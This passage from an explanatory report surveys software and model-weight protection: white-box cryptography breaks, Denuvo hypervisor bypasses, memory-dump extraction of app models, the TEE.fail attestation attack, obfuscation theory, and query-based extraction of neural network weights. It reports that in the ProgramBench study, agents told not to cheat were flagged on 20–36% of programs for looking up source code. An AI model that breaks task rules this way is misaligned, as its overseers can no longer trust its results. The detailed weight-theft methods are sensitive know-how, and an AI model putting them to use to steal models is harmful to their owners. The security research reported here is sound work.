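where $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public number. In a white-box program the attacker can switch off the random number generator, so the designers had to calculate $k$ from the message. Some of their formulas gave the same $k$ for two different messages, and that is fatal. Take $n = 101$, and suppose two messages with fingerprints 10 and 20 produce signatures with $r = 3$ in both cases and $s = 87$ and $89$. Then $k = (20 - 10)/(89 - 87) = 5$, and $d = (5 \times 87 - 10)/3 = 7$, with all the arithmetic done modulo 101. Barbu and colleagues, whose team included the attackers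 who broke the most entries, found repeated values of $k$ in 60% of the programs. Simply logging what each program passed to a standard arithmetic library exposed the keys of 32%.

The contests may make white-box cryptography look weaker than it is in commercial use. Anyone could enter, so some of the programs were poor. Entrants also had to publish C source code, while a company would ship a compiled program and replace it regularly. On the other hand, the attackers were working for recognition and very little money, with a top prize of $600 in 2024 (WhibOx, 2024).

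### What a delay is worth: Denuvo

A protection that fails after a few weeks can still pay for itself if the seller earns most of the money in those weeks. Computer games are the best way to measure this because sales are concentrated around the release and pirates announce the day they break a game. Many publishers use Irdeto's Denuvo, which first appeared in 2014. It adds checks throughout a game's code that look for tampering and tie the copy to one machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, Denuvo identifies the buyer's hardware, limits the number of activations and contacts its servers from time to time.

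William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue Denuvo protects. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes his sample as 86 Denuvo games that came out on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked within days, and others much later or never. Volckmann treated that timing as random and compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games still protected at the same age. Publishers don't release weekly sales, so he estimated them from the number of user reviews and players.

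Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* estimates that a crack in the first week cost a game 20% of its revenue, and one that appeared after six weeks cost 5%. After twelve weeks, games earned so little that a crack made almost no difference, and Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove Denuvo at hardly any cost. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19%, but heise's *Games* reports an average of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

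The estimates depend on the timing of cracks being random. If crackers targeted the most popular games first, cracked and uncracked games would differ in ways other than being cracked. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked early, though crackers may have chosen by something he couldn't measure. Reviews and player counts are also rough substitutes for sales.

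Denuvo almost entirely stopped delaying pirates in 2026. Until then, crackers had to find and remove the checks in each game, which could take months. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* explains that pirates now leave the game mostly unchanged and install a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls what the software above it can learn about the processor. When Denuvo's checks query the hardware, the hypervisor returns the values that a legitimate copy would get. *Resident Evil Requiem*, one of the year's biggest games, was available this way within hours of its release.

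Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, reports that pirates can now get around Denuvo in every known PC game except a few virtual-reality titles. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* limits the claim to single-player games. To use the bypass, players have to switch off much of Windows' own security and give a pirate's program complete control of their computer. Full cracks don't require this, but they still take longer. Maruccia (2026), in *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*, says that a cracker called Voices38 removed Denuvo from the game in less than two months. That delay would still have covered most of the period that matters in Volckmann's estimates.

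*Requiem* sold five million copies in its first five days even though a free version was circulating. That figure probably includes console copies, and nobody knows how many more it would have sold without the free version, but a publisher might reasonably question whether Denuvo was worth paying for.

Irdeto says it is working on updated protection. It has also sued the hacker Voices38, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported on 18 September. Ten days later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that the group known for the bypasses had shut down, after a member named legal action as a concern. The method is public, though, so others can continue the work unless Irdeto finds a technical fix.

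### Model weights in phone apps

A model that runs on a phone works without a connection and keeps the user's photos and voice off other people's servers, but it also puts the weights on the phone. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined how well app makers protected such weights. They collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained a machine learning model, mostly for jobs like recognising faces or reading bank cards. In 602 of these, or 41%, the model was an unencrypted file that anyone could steal by downloading and unpacking the app.

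The other apps encrypted their models, and Sun and colleagues attacked some of those too. When an app needs its model, it decrypts the file into a block of memory, lets the machine learning library read it, and then releases the block. The researchers used Frida, a free tool that inserts code into running apps, to copy every large block just before its release. They recognised a block as a model if it contained words that machine learning libraries store alongside the weights, such as "relu", or if it was exactly as large as the encrypted file.

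The researchers tried this on 82 apps but could get the model to run in only 29, partly because many of the Chinese apps offered loans and required a local bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. Many apps use the same models from the same suppliers, so these 18 extractions exposed models in 347 apps. The researchers chose some of the apps for their popularity, so 62% isn't a fair estimate for all encrypted models. But they deliberately used a simple attack, and a more skilled attacker would probably have extracted models from some of the other 11.

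Extra layers of encryption did not protect one loan app's models. The app encrypted each model, packed them together and encrypted the package, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. The maker of a malware detector left its model unencrypted but encrypted the list of input features, so that a thief wouldn't know what to feed the model. Sun and colleagues intercepted the decryption and got the list.

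Stolen weights are easier to reuse than a stolen game. Denuvo's checks are part of the game's code, so a pirate has to remove them or feed them false data. A model file contains only numbers and a description of how to use them, so any checks the seller adds are in the app around it. Sun and colleagues found that more than 81% of the apps contained models that would run directly in common machine learning software. One supplier charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline, which gave thieves a good reason to try. In 60 cases, different companies' apps contained the same licence file, so some thieves may not have needed to extract anything.

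The researchers contacted twelve companies and heard back from five. One hadn't known that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for phones with hardware that could.

App makers may well encrypt more of their models today, and the models are certainly larger than those Sun and colleagues studied, where none of the extracted models listed in the paper exceeded 20 megabytes. But any phone or browser that runs a model in ordinary memory still has the weakness they exploited, because the processor has to read the unencrypted weights.

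### Moving the secret into hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to solve this problem. It is an area of a processor that the operating system, and therefore the machine's owner, cannot look into. At least in server versions, the processor encrypts any data that leaves it, including data sent to the machine's own memory.

The owner of a model also needs to know that a customer's machine has such an area and is running the right program in it, and remote attestation provides evidence of both. For example, a company that wants to install its model on a hospital's server sends the weights in encrypted form, along with a program that can run them. The processor loads the program into the TEE, calculates its fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a secret attestation key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The company checks the signature and compares the fingerprint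 with that of its own program. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the company sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the TEE. The hospital can then use the model but, if the hardware works as promised, can't copy it.

Running a whole model inside a phone's TEE can be too slow, because programs there cannot easily use the phone's graphics processor (GPU). More than half of the apps in the study by Sun and colleagues used the GPU to run their models. Designers have therefore proposed splitting the model, with a few important layers in the TEE and the rest on the GPU.

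*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) questions whether such a split is secure. The layers outside the TEE are in ordinary memory, where their weights are as exposed as those in any other app, so the attacker only has to replace the hidden layers. If the model's owner adapted a published model, which is common, the attacker can take the missing layers from that published model and train them on the app's answers until the whole model behaves like the original. The attacker needs software control over a device they already own, but doesn't have to physically open the phone.

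Server chips have fewer such limits. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP technologies can protect an entire virtual machine, and Nvidia has extended the protection to its GPUs, so a large model can run entirely inside the protected environment. *TEE.fail*, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025, undermines all three companies' protections.

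The attacker opens the server and places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record everything that passes. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but according to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers built theirs from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000. The recorded data is encrypted, but SC Media reports that Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted data. The attacker can then tell when a value repeats, and with enough repetitions can work out what some of the values are.

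The researchers used this to extract cryptographic keys, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. A dishonest hospital with such a key could sign a false report about its server. The company would see a valid signature and the right fingerprint and send the decryption key for its weights to an unprotected machine. The researchers demonstrated the crucial step on Nvidia's system by running AI workloads outside any TEE while still passing the attestation check.

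Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, SC Media reports. SecurityWeek stresses that the attack requires physical access to the server, so a thief can't carry it out over the internet. A cloud company can keep strangers out of its buildings, so its customers mainly have to trust the company and its staff. But a customer who keeps the server on their own premises has unlimited time to carry out the attack, and a large model is worth far more than the $1,000 in parts the attack requires.

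Some attacks on TEEs don't need an interposer. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists software attacks on the server chips, as well as HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights from changes in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, but they can't easily change a memory encryption method built into the chip.

A TEE still makes theft much harder than it was for the phone apps, where someone with a free tool could sometimes extract a model in an afternoon. A developer might accept the remaining risk for a small model, or for a customer that is bound by a contract and has a reputation to protect. For its most valuable weights, the developer would also want to control the building that houses the hardware, and at that point it could simply run the server itself.

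## What can be learned about a program from its answers alone?

A developer that runs a program on its own server gives customers black-box access, meaning they can only choose inputs and see outputs. Cryptographers use the same kind of access as their standard for a perfect obfuscator. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a 2001 paper) calls an obfuscated program a "virtual black box" if people who have its code can work out nothing from it that they couldn't work out by running the program on inputs of their choice.

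*Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) uses a credit card number to illustrate what obfuscation can and cannot hide. If a program prints its owner's card number whenever someone enters 0, the obfuscated version must print it too, because obfuscation must not change what the program does. But the obfuscated version must not reveal a card number that appears only in a comment in the original code.

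The formal definition has three conditions. The obfuscated program $O(P)$ must compute the same function as the original $P$. It may be larger and slower, but only by a polynomial factor. Finally, for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\right| \le \alpha(|P|)$$

The attacker reads the obfuscated code and answers a yes-or-no question about the program, where 1 means yes. The simulator gets only the program's size, written $1^{|P|}$, and the ability to query $P$, which the superscript $P$ indicates. The permitted difference $\alpha$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the program's size. If the attacker answers yes 80% of the time, the simulator must answer yes almost exactly 80% of the time.

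Barak and colleagues had to limit the definition of obfuscation to yes-or-no questions about the program, because anyone who holds the obfuscated code already has a working copy, while someone who can only query the program often can't produce one.

### A program that no obfuscator can hide

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets this standard for every program. Their proof uses two small programs that share two random secrets, ALPHA and BETA:

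```python
def C(x):
    return BETA if x == ALPHA else 0

def D(program):
    return 1 if program(ALPHA) == BETA else 0
```

`C` is a password check that returns BETA for the right password and 0 for everything else. `D` takes another program as input, runs it on that password and checks whether it returns BETA.

Someone who has the code of both programs can run `D` on `C` and get 1. This works however badly the obfuscator has scrambled them, since the attacker only has to run the code, not understand it. Someone with only black-box access has no code for `C` to give to `D`. They can guess passwords for `C` or submit their own programs to `D`, but if the secrets are 128 bits long, a billion attempts have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of producing anything but zeros. To them, `C` looks just like a program that always returns 0. Having the code therefore lets an attacker learn whether `C` ever returns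 anything else, which they can't learn from queries.

Barak and colleagues extended the result to a single program by merging the two into one, with a switch that selects `C` or `D`. An attacker who has the merged program can split it again and give one half to the other as input.

If programs accept only inputs of a fixed length, the obfuscated `C` may be too long to submit to `D`. The proof therefore uses a modified `D` that gives out the password in encrypted form, one bit at a time, performs logical operations on encrypted bits, and reveals the password to anyone who submits an encrypted BETA. An attacker with the code of `C` can carry out its steps one by one on the encrypted password to produce an encrypted BETA. Someone without the code doesn't know which steps to carry out.

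Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose entire source code an attacker can rebuild from any equivalent program, even though queries reveal nothing useful about it. An obfuscator cannot protect these programs even if it has unlimited computing time or is allowed to make occasional mistakes. If some widely believed assumptions hold, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the result extends to shallow circuits whose gates, like simple neurons, add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

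They concede that their counterexample is somewhat contrived. Ordinary programs do not test other programs for a secret password, so someone might still be able to hide a pricing rule or a trained neural network. The proof rules out only a general-purpose tool with this guarantee.

In a non-technical essay about the result, Barak argues that practical obfuscation has "fuzzy" security, meaning nobody states exactly what it is supposed to guarantee. Someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, someone else breaks it, and the cycle starts again. White-box cryptography went through the same cycle. Barak adds that testing can't replace a definition of security, since a product may work for months with ordinary users and then fail on the strange inputs an attacker chooses.

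### A weaker promise

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart with any feasible amount of work. For example, a shop could calculate its members' discounted price as `price - price / 10` or as `(9 * price + 9) / 10`. With whole-number division, both formulas give the same result for every price, so 250 becomes 225 either way. If the shop obfuscated its program with iO, a buyer could not tell which formula it had used, just as the buyer of the one-neuron network could not tell whether its weights were 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

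The impossibility proof does not apply to iO, because iO only has to hide differences between equivalent programs, and every program equivalent to the merged one reveals its secrets. At first this guarantee seems too weak to be useful. Showing that iO protects a secret in a program seems to require an equivalent program that doesn't leak the secret, and Barak asks why anyone who had such a program wouldn't just use it.

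Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can hide a secret in a program $P$ if some equivalent program $Q$ hides it, even if nobody ever finds $Q$. If the two programs have the same size, which padding can ensure, their iO versions are indistinguishable. Anyone who holds $Q$ can compute its iO version, so that version reveals nothing that $Q$ doesn't. The iO version of $P$ therefore hides the secret as well. In this sense iO is as good as any other obfuscator that makes programs no larger than the padding allows.

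Cryptographers also found indirect uses for iO. In 2013 Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate construction of iO and used it to build functional encryption. Functional encryption lets someone hand out a key that reveals only part of what an encrypted message contains. In Barak's example, a colleague can decrypt Barak's emails only if they mention a "Foosball table".

### Why iO does not yet protect real software

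The early constructions relied on mathematical assumptions that researchers had made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that relies only on problems with a long history of study. They assume that four tasks are extremely hard:

- solving linear equations when every equation contains a small error (learning with errors)
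- solving linear equations when most are exact but a few are completely wrong (learning parity with noise)
- telling a random string from one that a very simple generator has stretched out of a shorter string
- a variant of the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies much of today's public-key cryptography

If all four are as hard as cryptographers think, iO exists for every program. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the result amazing as theory but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking several days. Barak mentions an earlier implementation from 2014 that turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a thousand gates, and a language model with seven billion weights performs billions of multiplications for every token.

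Constructions have improved a lot since then. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) speeds up the step in which older schemes repeat an encryption for every bit of the input. The estimated speedup is a factor of at least $2^{118}$, or about 3 × 10³⁵, but by the paper's own estimates the rest of the calculation takes more than 10³³ times as long as the improved step. The scheme also relies on a new assumption, and the paper's June 2026 revision still describes iO as "far from practical". *Machina iO*, the 2026 roadmap of PSE, a research group in the Ethereum community, includes the goal of obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, which is enough for eight characters of text.

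Overhead this large does not seem to be theoretically necessary. Lu, Mazor and colleagues prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that, under a standard assumption, efficient iO must add on the order of $s/\log s$ gates to a circuit of $s$ gates. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 3% for a billion gates. Someone may yet find a practical method, but no developer can use iO to ship a language model today.

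### What a server hides, and what it can't

A server meets the black-box standard for any program, including the one in the impossibility proof, because the customer never gets the code. To meet it in practice, the developer has to count everything a customer can observe as part of the answer. Barak and colleagues include a program's running time, for example, because anyone who runs the program can measure it. A language model's answer also includes any logprobs the interface returns.

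A server that prints a credit card number when someone enters 0 reveals the number even if users can't see its code. The virtual black box was never meant to hide what a program's answers reveal, and how much they reveal varies enormously from one program to another.

At one extreme, an outsider can learn a function completely from queries, so even a perfect black box does not protect it. Barak and colleagues point out that perfect obfuscation is trivial for such functions. The obfuscator can query the program, learn the function and publish the resulting program, which contains nothing that a customer couldn't have found out the same way.

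Finite automata come close to this extreme. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and reads inputs one at a time, and its current state and the next input determine its next state. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that recovers such a machine exactly using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm resets the machine, gives it a sequence of inputs and observes the output. In an equivalence query, it submits a proposed model and is told whether the model is right. If the model is wrong, the reply includes a sequence on which the model and the machine disagree.

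Take a lamp with two buttons, A and B. A switches the lamp on or off, and B does nothing. The learner can press the buttons and reset the lamp, but doesn't know what either button does.

| Buttons pressed | Lamp | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| none | off | Call this state 1 |
| A | on | The lamp looks different, so this is state 2 |
| B | off | B seems to leave state 1 unchanged |
| A, A | off | A seems to lead from state 2 back to state 1 |
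| A, B | on | B seems to leave state 2 unchanged |

After five membership queries, the learner has a complete model with two states. It submits the model as an equivalence query, receives confirmation that the model is correct, and stops.

Suppose instead that the lamp never lights again after the second press of A. The same five queries give the same answers, so the learner proposes the same model. This time the reply is the counterexample A, A, A, after which the model predicts light but the real lamp stays dark. The learner compares the lamp before any presses with the lamp after two presses of A. Both are off, but another press of A lights only the first, so these must be different states. With a few more queries, L* finds the correct model, which has three states.

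For a machine with $n$ states and $k$ possible inputs, L* makes at most $n - 1$ wrong proposals. If the longest counterexample has $m$ inputs, L* needs at most on the order of $k m n^2$ membership queries, which is practical even for machines with hundreds of states.

But outsiders rarely have anyone to answer equivalence queries, so they can only try many sequences and hope that one exposes any error in their model. If a lamp has a hidden function that requires 20 presses in the right order, there are about a million sequences to try, and with 128 presses there are far too many to try. The password check in the proof by Barak and colleagues exploits the same weakness.

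Pseudorandom functions are at the other extreme. Without the function's secret key, no feasible number of queries lets anyone distinguish its outputs from random ones. Cryptographers believe that AES, the cipher that white-box designers tried to protect, behaves almost exactly like this. A customer who sends a server a billion blocks to encrypt learns those billion results, but can predict the result for a new block essentially no better than by guessing. The AES algorithm is public and short, so its security depends entirely on the 16 secret bytes of the key rather than on the program's complexity.

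Most attackers in the 2017 white-box contest found the key bytes by watching the programs run. They couldn't have done this if a server had returned only the encrypted blocks. A server therefore makes an enormous difference for a cipher and almost none for a simple lamp. Neural networks fall in between, and researchers have recovered the weights of some small ones from queries.

### Working replacements without the code

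Long before AI agents, programmers were recreating software by observing how it behaved. In the early 1990s the Australian programmer Andrew Tridgell began writing Samba, which lets Unix and Linux computers share files with Windows machines. Microsoft's source code was secret, so he studied how its clients and servers communicated over the network.

Tridgell later compared the method to learning French by sitting in a café and writing down what customers ask for and what the waiter brings. Similarly, the Samba developers recorded network traffic and worked out which bytes meant, say, a file's size. But an eavesdropper learns only the words that customers use. Tridgell suggested stepping on the waiter's toe to learn some swear words. For the protocol, this meant making requests that were bound to fail, such as opening a file that didn't exist, and noting the error codes.

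The developers could provoke as many errors as they wanted because they had Microsoft's server software on their own machines. In *How Samba was written*, a short post about Tridgell's account, the blogger pavkam points out that this is much harder with a public server, whose operator can ban anyone who seems to be hacking it. Companies that sell access to AI models can do the same.

Samba's developers built a working substitute for a Windows file server without ever recovering Microsoft's code. But their method was slow and left gaps, and Microsoft's protocol documentation, which they obtained after a European competition case, helped considerably.

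Volunteers used similar methods to write bnetd, a replacement for Battle.net, the service that players of Blizzard's games used to find opponents online. They logged the traffic between the games and Blizzard's servers and wrote a server that replied well enough for players to use it instead. But Battle.net also checked whether each player's copy had a valid key. The volunteers could not reproduce this check from the traffic, because it depended on information that Blizzard kept private. Their server accepted every key, and Blizzard sued successfully.

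Researchers have automated part of this work. A connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with messages in a prescribed order, so every TLS implementation contains a state machine that determines what it accepts next. In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, de Ruiter and Poll (2015) used automata learning to infer these machines from black-box tests alone. The slides for the talk, which have the same title (de Ruiter, 2015), describe the inferred models as Mealy machines, which are automata that produce an output for every input.

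de Ruiter and Poll then looked for behaviour that should not be there. A server that accepted a customer's data before encryption had started, for instance, would show up as an extra arrow in the diagram. Every implementation they tested produced a different state machine, so an outsider can also use the method to find out which software a server runs. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, did this systematically with models of more than 200 versions of two major implementations.

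The learned machines show which messages a server accepts and in what order, but not its source code or its private key. According to the slides, the method will also not find carefully hidden backdoors. A backdoor that opens only after one particular long message presents the same problem as the lamp with 128 secret presses.

The best-known case of rebuilt software, the BIOS of IBM's personal computer, relied on access to the source code. The BIOS is the built-in program that starts the machine and controls basic parts such as the keyboard. IBM printed its complete source code in a technical manual. Phoenix Technologies, which sold a compatible BIOS to other manufacturers, used what is now called a clean room. One group of engineers read IBM's code and described what each function did, and someone who had never seen the code wrote a new program from the description. Phoenix did this so it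 could prove in court that nobody had copied IBM's code. Its success therefore provides little evidence about how much outsiders can learn without the code.

### AI agents as imitators

In 2026 several research groups began testing whether AI agents could do what the Samba developers did. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents compiled versions of 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg, along with each program's user documentation. The agents could run a program as often as they liked but could not read its file, which ruled out decompilers, and they had no internet access. Their task was to write a program that behaved the same way, using any programming language. Hidden tests, typically about 770 per program, then compared the two programs' outputs.

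None of the nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Its attempts cost $3.81 on average. The agents did better on small tools and fell far short on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

These scores probably understate what agents can do. The models date from early 2026 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Many agents also made little effort. GPT 5.4 typically issued 17 commands and wrote almost all its code in a single step. Across all models, agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of attempts, usually long before time ran out. Agents in later projects did more work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system for the same benchmark in which one agent can start up to 32 others at a time to explore the program and write code.

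The original programs are public, though, so a model may remember some of their source code from training. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, instructs agents to work from observed behaviour even if they recognise the program, but an instruction can't make a model forget what it has learned. Yang and colleagues tried to limit the advantage of remembering the source code by requiring a different programming language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell noticeably, but those of the three GPT models rose slightly, so the test doesn't settle how much the agents relied on memory.

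In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the agents internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20–36% of the programs, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed with one another, so these percentages are rough.

The agents' programs had little in common with the originals. The typical solution that passed at least three quarters of the tests had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Yang and colleagues warn that a program that passes every test may still behave differently on untested inputs. An outsider using L* has the same problem, since no finite set of tests can replace an equivalence query.

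Other benchmarks take away the documentation or limit what the agent can try. In *GameReplica* (2026), agents had to work out the rules of 25 web games by playing them and watching the screen, then write their own versions. The best agent scored 71.6% overall and the others between 4.0% and 43.0%. In *RevengeBench* (2026), agents must reconstruct programs that play games. They can watch a program's matches and design opponents to test its responses, but can't put it in a position the game's rules don't allow.

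*SWE-Recreation* (Ding, 2026), a benchmark built on real websites and mobile apps, distinguishes three ways an agent can fail at this kind of task: it may never discover a feature, it may misread what it sees, or it may understand a feature and still be unable to program it. Better programming skills help only with the last. ProgramBench makes discovery fairly easy because the documentation lists the available commands. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented command. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because it accepts any text as input.

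## Can a network's exact weights be recovered by asking it questions?

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated a network's weights as a secret key and the network as an unusual cipher that the attacker can feed any input. They argued that it would be very surprising if networks resisted this kind of attack. Cryptographers needed decades to learn how to design ciphers that don't give away their keys, while developers train neural networks to be accurate and nobody designs them to withstand cryptanalysis.

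Mathematicians had worked on the problem since the early 1990s, with some discouraging results. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, mention a proof by Blum and Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-neuron network fits a given set of examples, which means no known method does this efficiently in every case. But the proof concerns attackers working from examples that someone else chose. Attackers who choose their own inputs can look for the places where a network's behaviour changes abruptly.

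### Flat pieces and kinks

A ReLU neuron either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its graph is a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are two inputs). Wherever a neuron switches, the graph has a kink, a sudden change in slope.

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

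$$f(x) = 3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$$

The attacker knows the layout but none of the four numbers. Querying two nearby points gives the slope at any place:

| Queries | Answers | Slope | Equation of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | $y = 0$ |
| 3 and 3.1 | 6 and 6.3 | 3 | $y = 3x - 3$ |
| 10 and 10.1 | 15 and 15.1 | 1 | $y = x + 5$ |

The slopes differ, so there must be kinks in between. The first two lines meet at $x = 1$, at a height of 0, and the second and third meet at $x = 4$, at a height of 9. Two more queries confirm that $f(1) = 0$ and $f(4) = 9$. The slope rises by 3 at the first kink and falls by 2 at the second, so the attacker has found all four numbers with eight queries. The first and third lines meet at $x = -5$, outside the interval from 0 to 10, so an attacker who had compared only those two could still tell that the interval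 contains more than one kink.

If the network has several inputs, the attacker measures the change in slope along each of them. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2u + 5v - 1)$ and the network multiplies the result by 4. Crossing the kink in the direction of $u$ changes the slope by 8, and crossing it in the direction of $v$ changes it by 20. The ratio of 8 to 20 is the same as the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to 5. In general, for a point $x$ on a neuron's kink and a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction $\Delta$,

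$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta) + f(x-\epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon} = g\,|A\cdot\Delta|$$

where $A$ is the list of the neuron's incoming weights and $g$ is its effect on the output. The contributions of all the neurons that did not switch cancel out. For the kink at 4 and a step of 0.1, the left side is $(9.1 + 8.7 - 18)/0.1 = -2$.

### What the kinks leave open

The owner may apply the factor 3 before or after the ReLU, and may store the two neurons in either order. As with the one-neuron network, a thief can't distinguish these versions by querying the network, but can choose any of them because they all give the same outputs.

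Guessing a neuron's sign wrong, however, produces a different function. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$ is active to the right of 4, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(4-x)$ is active to the left. Multiplied by −2, both have a kink at 4 where the slope falls by 2. The slope of $f$ falls from 3 to 1 at that kink, which is consistent with either neuron, so we can't tell from the slopes which side the neuron is active on.

In this small example, the attacker can try all four combinations of the sides on which the two neurons are active. Far to the left, the slope would be 0 if both neurons were active on the right, −3 if only the first were active on the left, 2 if only the second were, and −1 if both were. The measured slope is 0, so both are active on the right. Trying every combination works for two neurons, but a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ combinations, or about $10^{77}$.

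### Peeling off the layers

In a network with several layers, a kink in the output can come from any of them. If the network has two inputs, they can be plotted on a flat map, where each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line across the whole map. A second-layer neuron's line bends where it crosses one of these lines, because the first-layer neuron switching there changes the second layer's input.

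In the 2020 attack, the attacker collects many kinks and calculates the weight ratios for each as if it belonged to the first layer. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios. Kinks from deeper neurons give ratios that look random, and the attacker discards them. Once the first layer is recovered, the attacker can calculate its output for any input without further queries, and can then apply the same method to the second layer.

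Later layers are harder to recover. The attacker can't set the second layer's inputs directly, so they have to move the original input in many directions, calculate what reaches the second layer, and solve a system of equations. On average, half of the neurons output zero at any point, which hides the weights attached to them. Each kink reveals only some of a neuron's weights, so the attacker has to combine several kinks. If one kink shows that the first three weights are in the ratio 2:5:1, and another shows that the third and fourth are in the ratio 3:6, then all four are in the ratio 2:5:1:2.

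Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. To correct these errors, the attack uses the recovered weights to predict where a neuron's kinks should be, searches for the real ones nearby, and adjusts the weights to fit.

These are the results for three of the networks. A name such as 80-40-20-1 stands for 80 inputs, layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output.

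| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest possible output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

Recovering the largest network, which recognised handwritten digits, took less than an hour and about 30 queries per weight. But the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received the raw output in 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote that adding noise, or returning only a label, would easily break the attack.

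The 2020 attack was limited to small networks because of how it recovered the signs. If each layer is sufficiently narrower than the one before, the attacker can push a single neuron slightly above or below its switching point, and only one of these pushes changes the output, which reveals the sign. Most useful networks have layers too wide for this, and for those the attack had to try every combination of signs.

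At the Eurocrypt cryptography conference in 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented the neuron wiggle, a method that replaces the exhaustive search. Starting from a neuron's kink, the attacker moves the input slightly in a direction chosen to affect that neuron much more than the others, then in the opposite direction. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is active. Other neurons can mask the difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 kinks and looks at the overall pattern.

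The test network had eight layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million weights, and was trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. It was 52% accurate, which is normal for such a simple design. The wiggle test got ten of the 2,048 signs wrong, all among the low-confidence results that the method checks again. The paper's abstract describes extracting all of a network's parameters, but this experiment recovered only the signs. The reported time of 32 minutes is a projection for a computer with 256 cores. At almost four minutes per neuron, a single core would need more than five days.

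### When the server returns only a label

A classifier often returns only a hard label, which is its top choice, such as "dog", without any scores. Small changes to the input usually don't change the label, so the attacker can't measure slopes directly.

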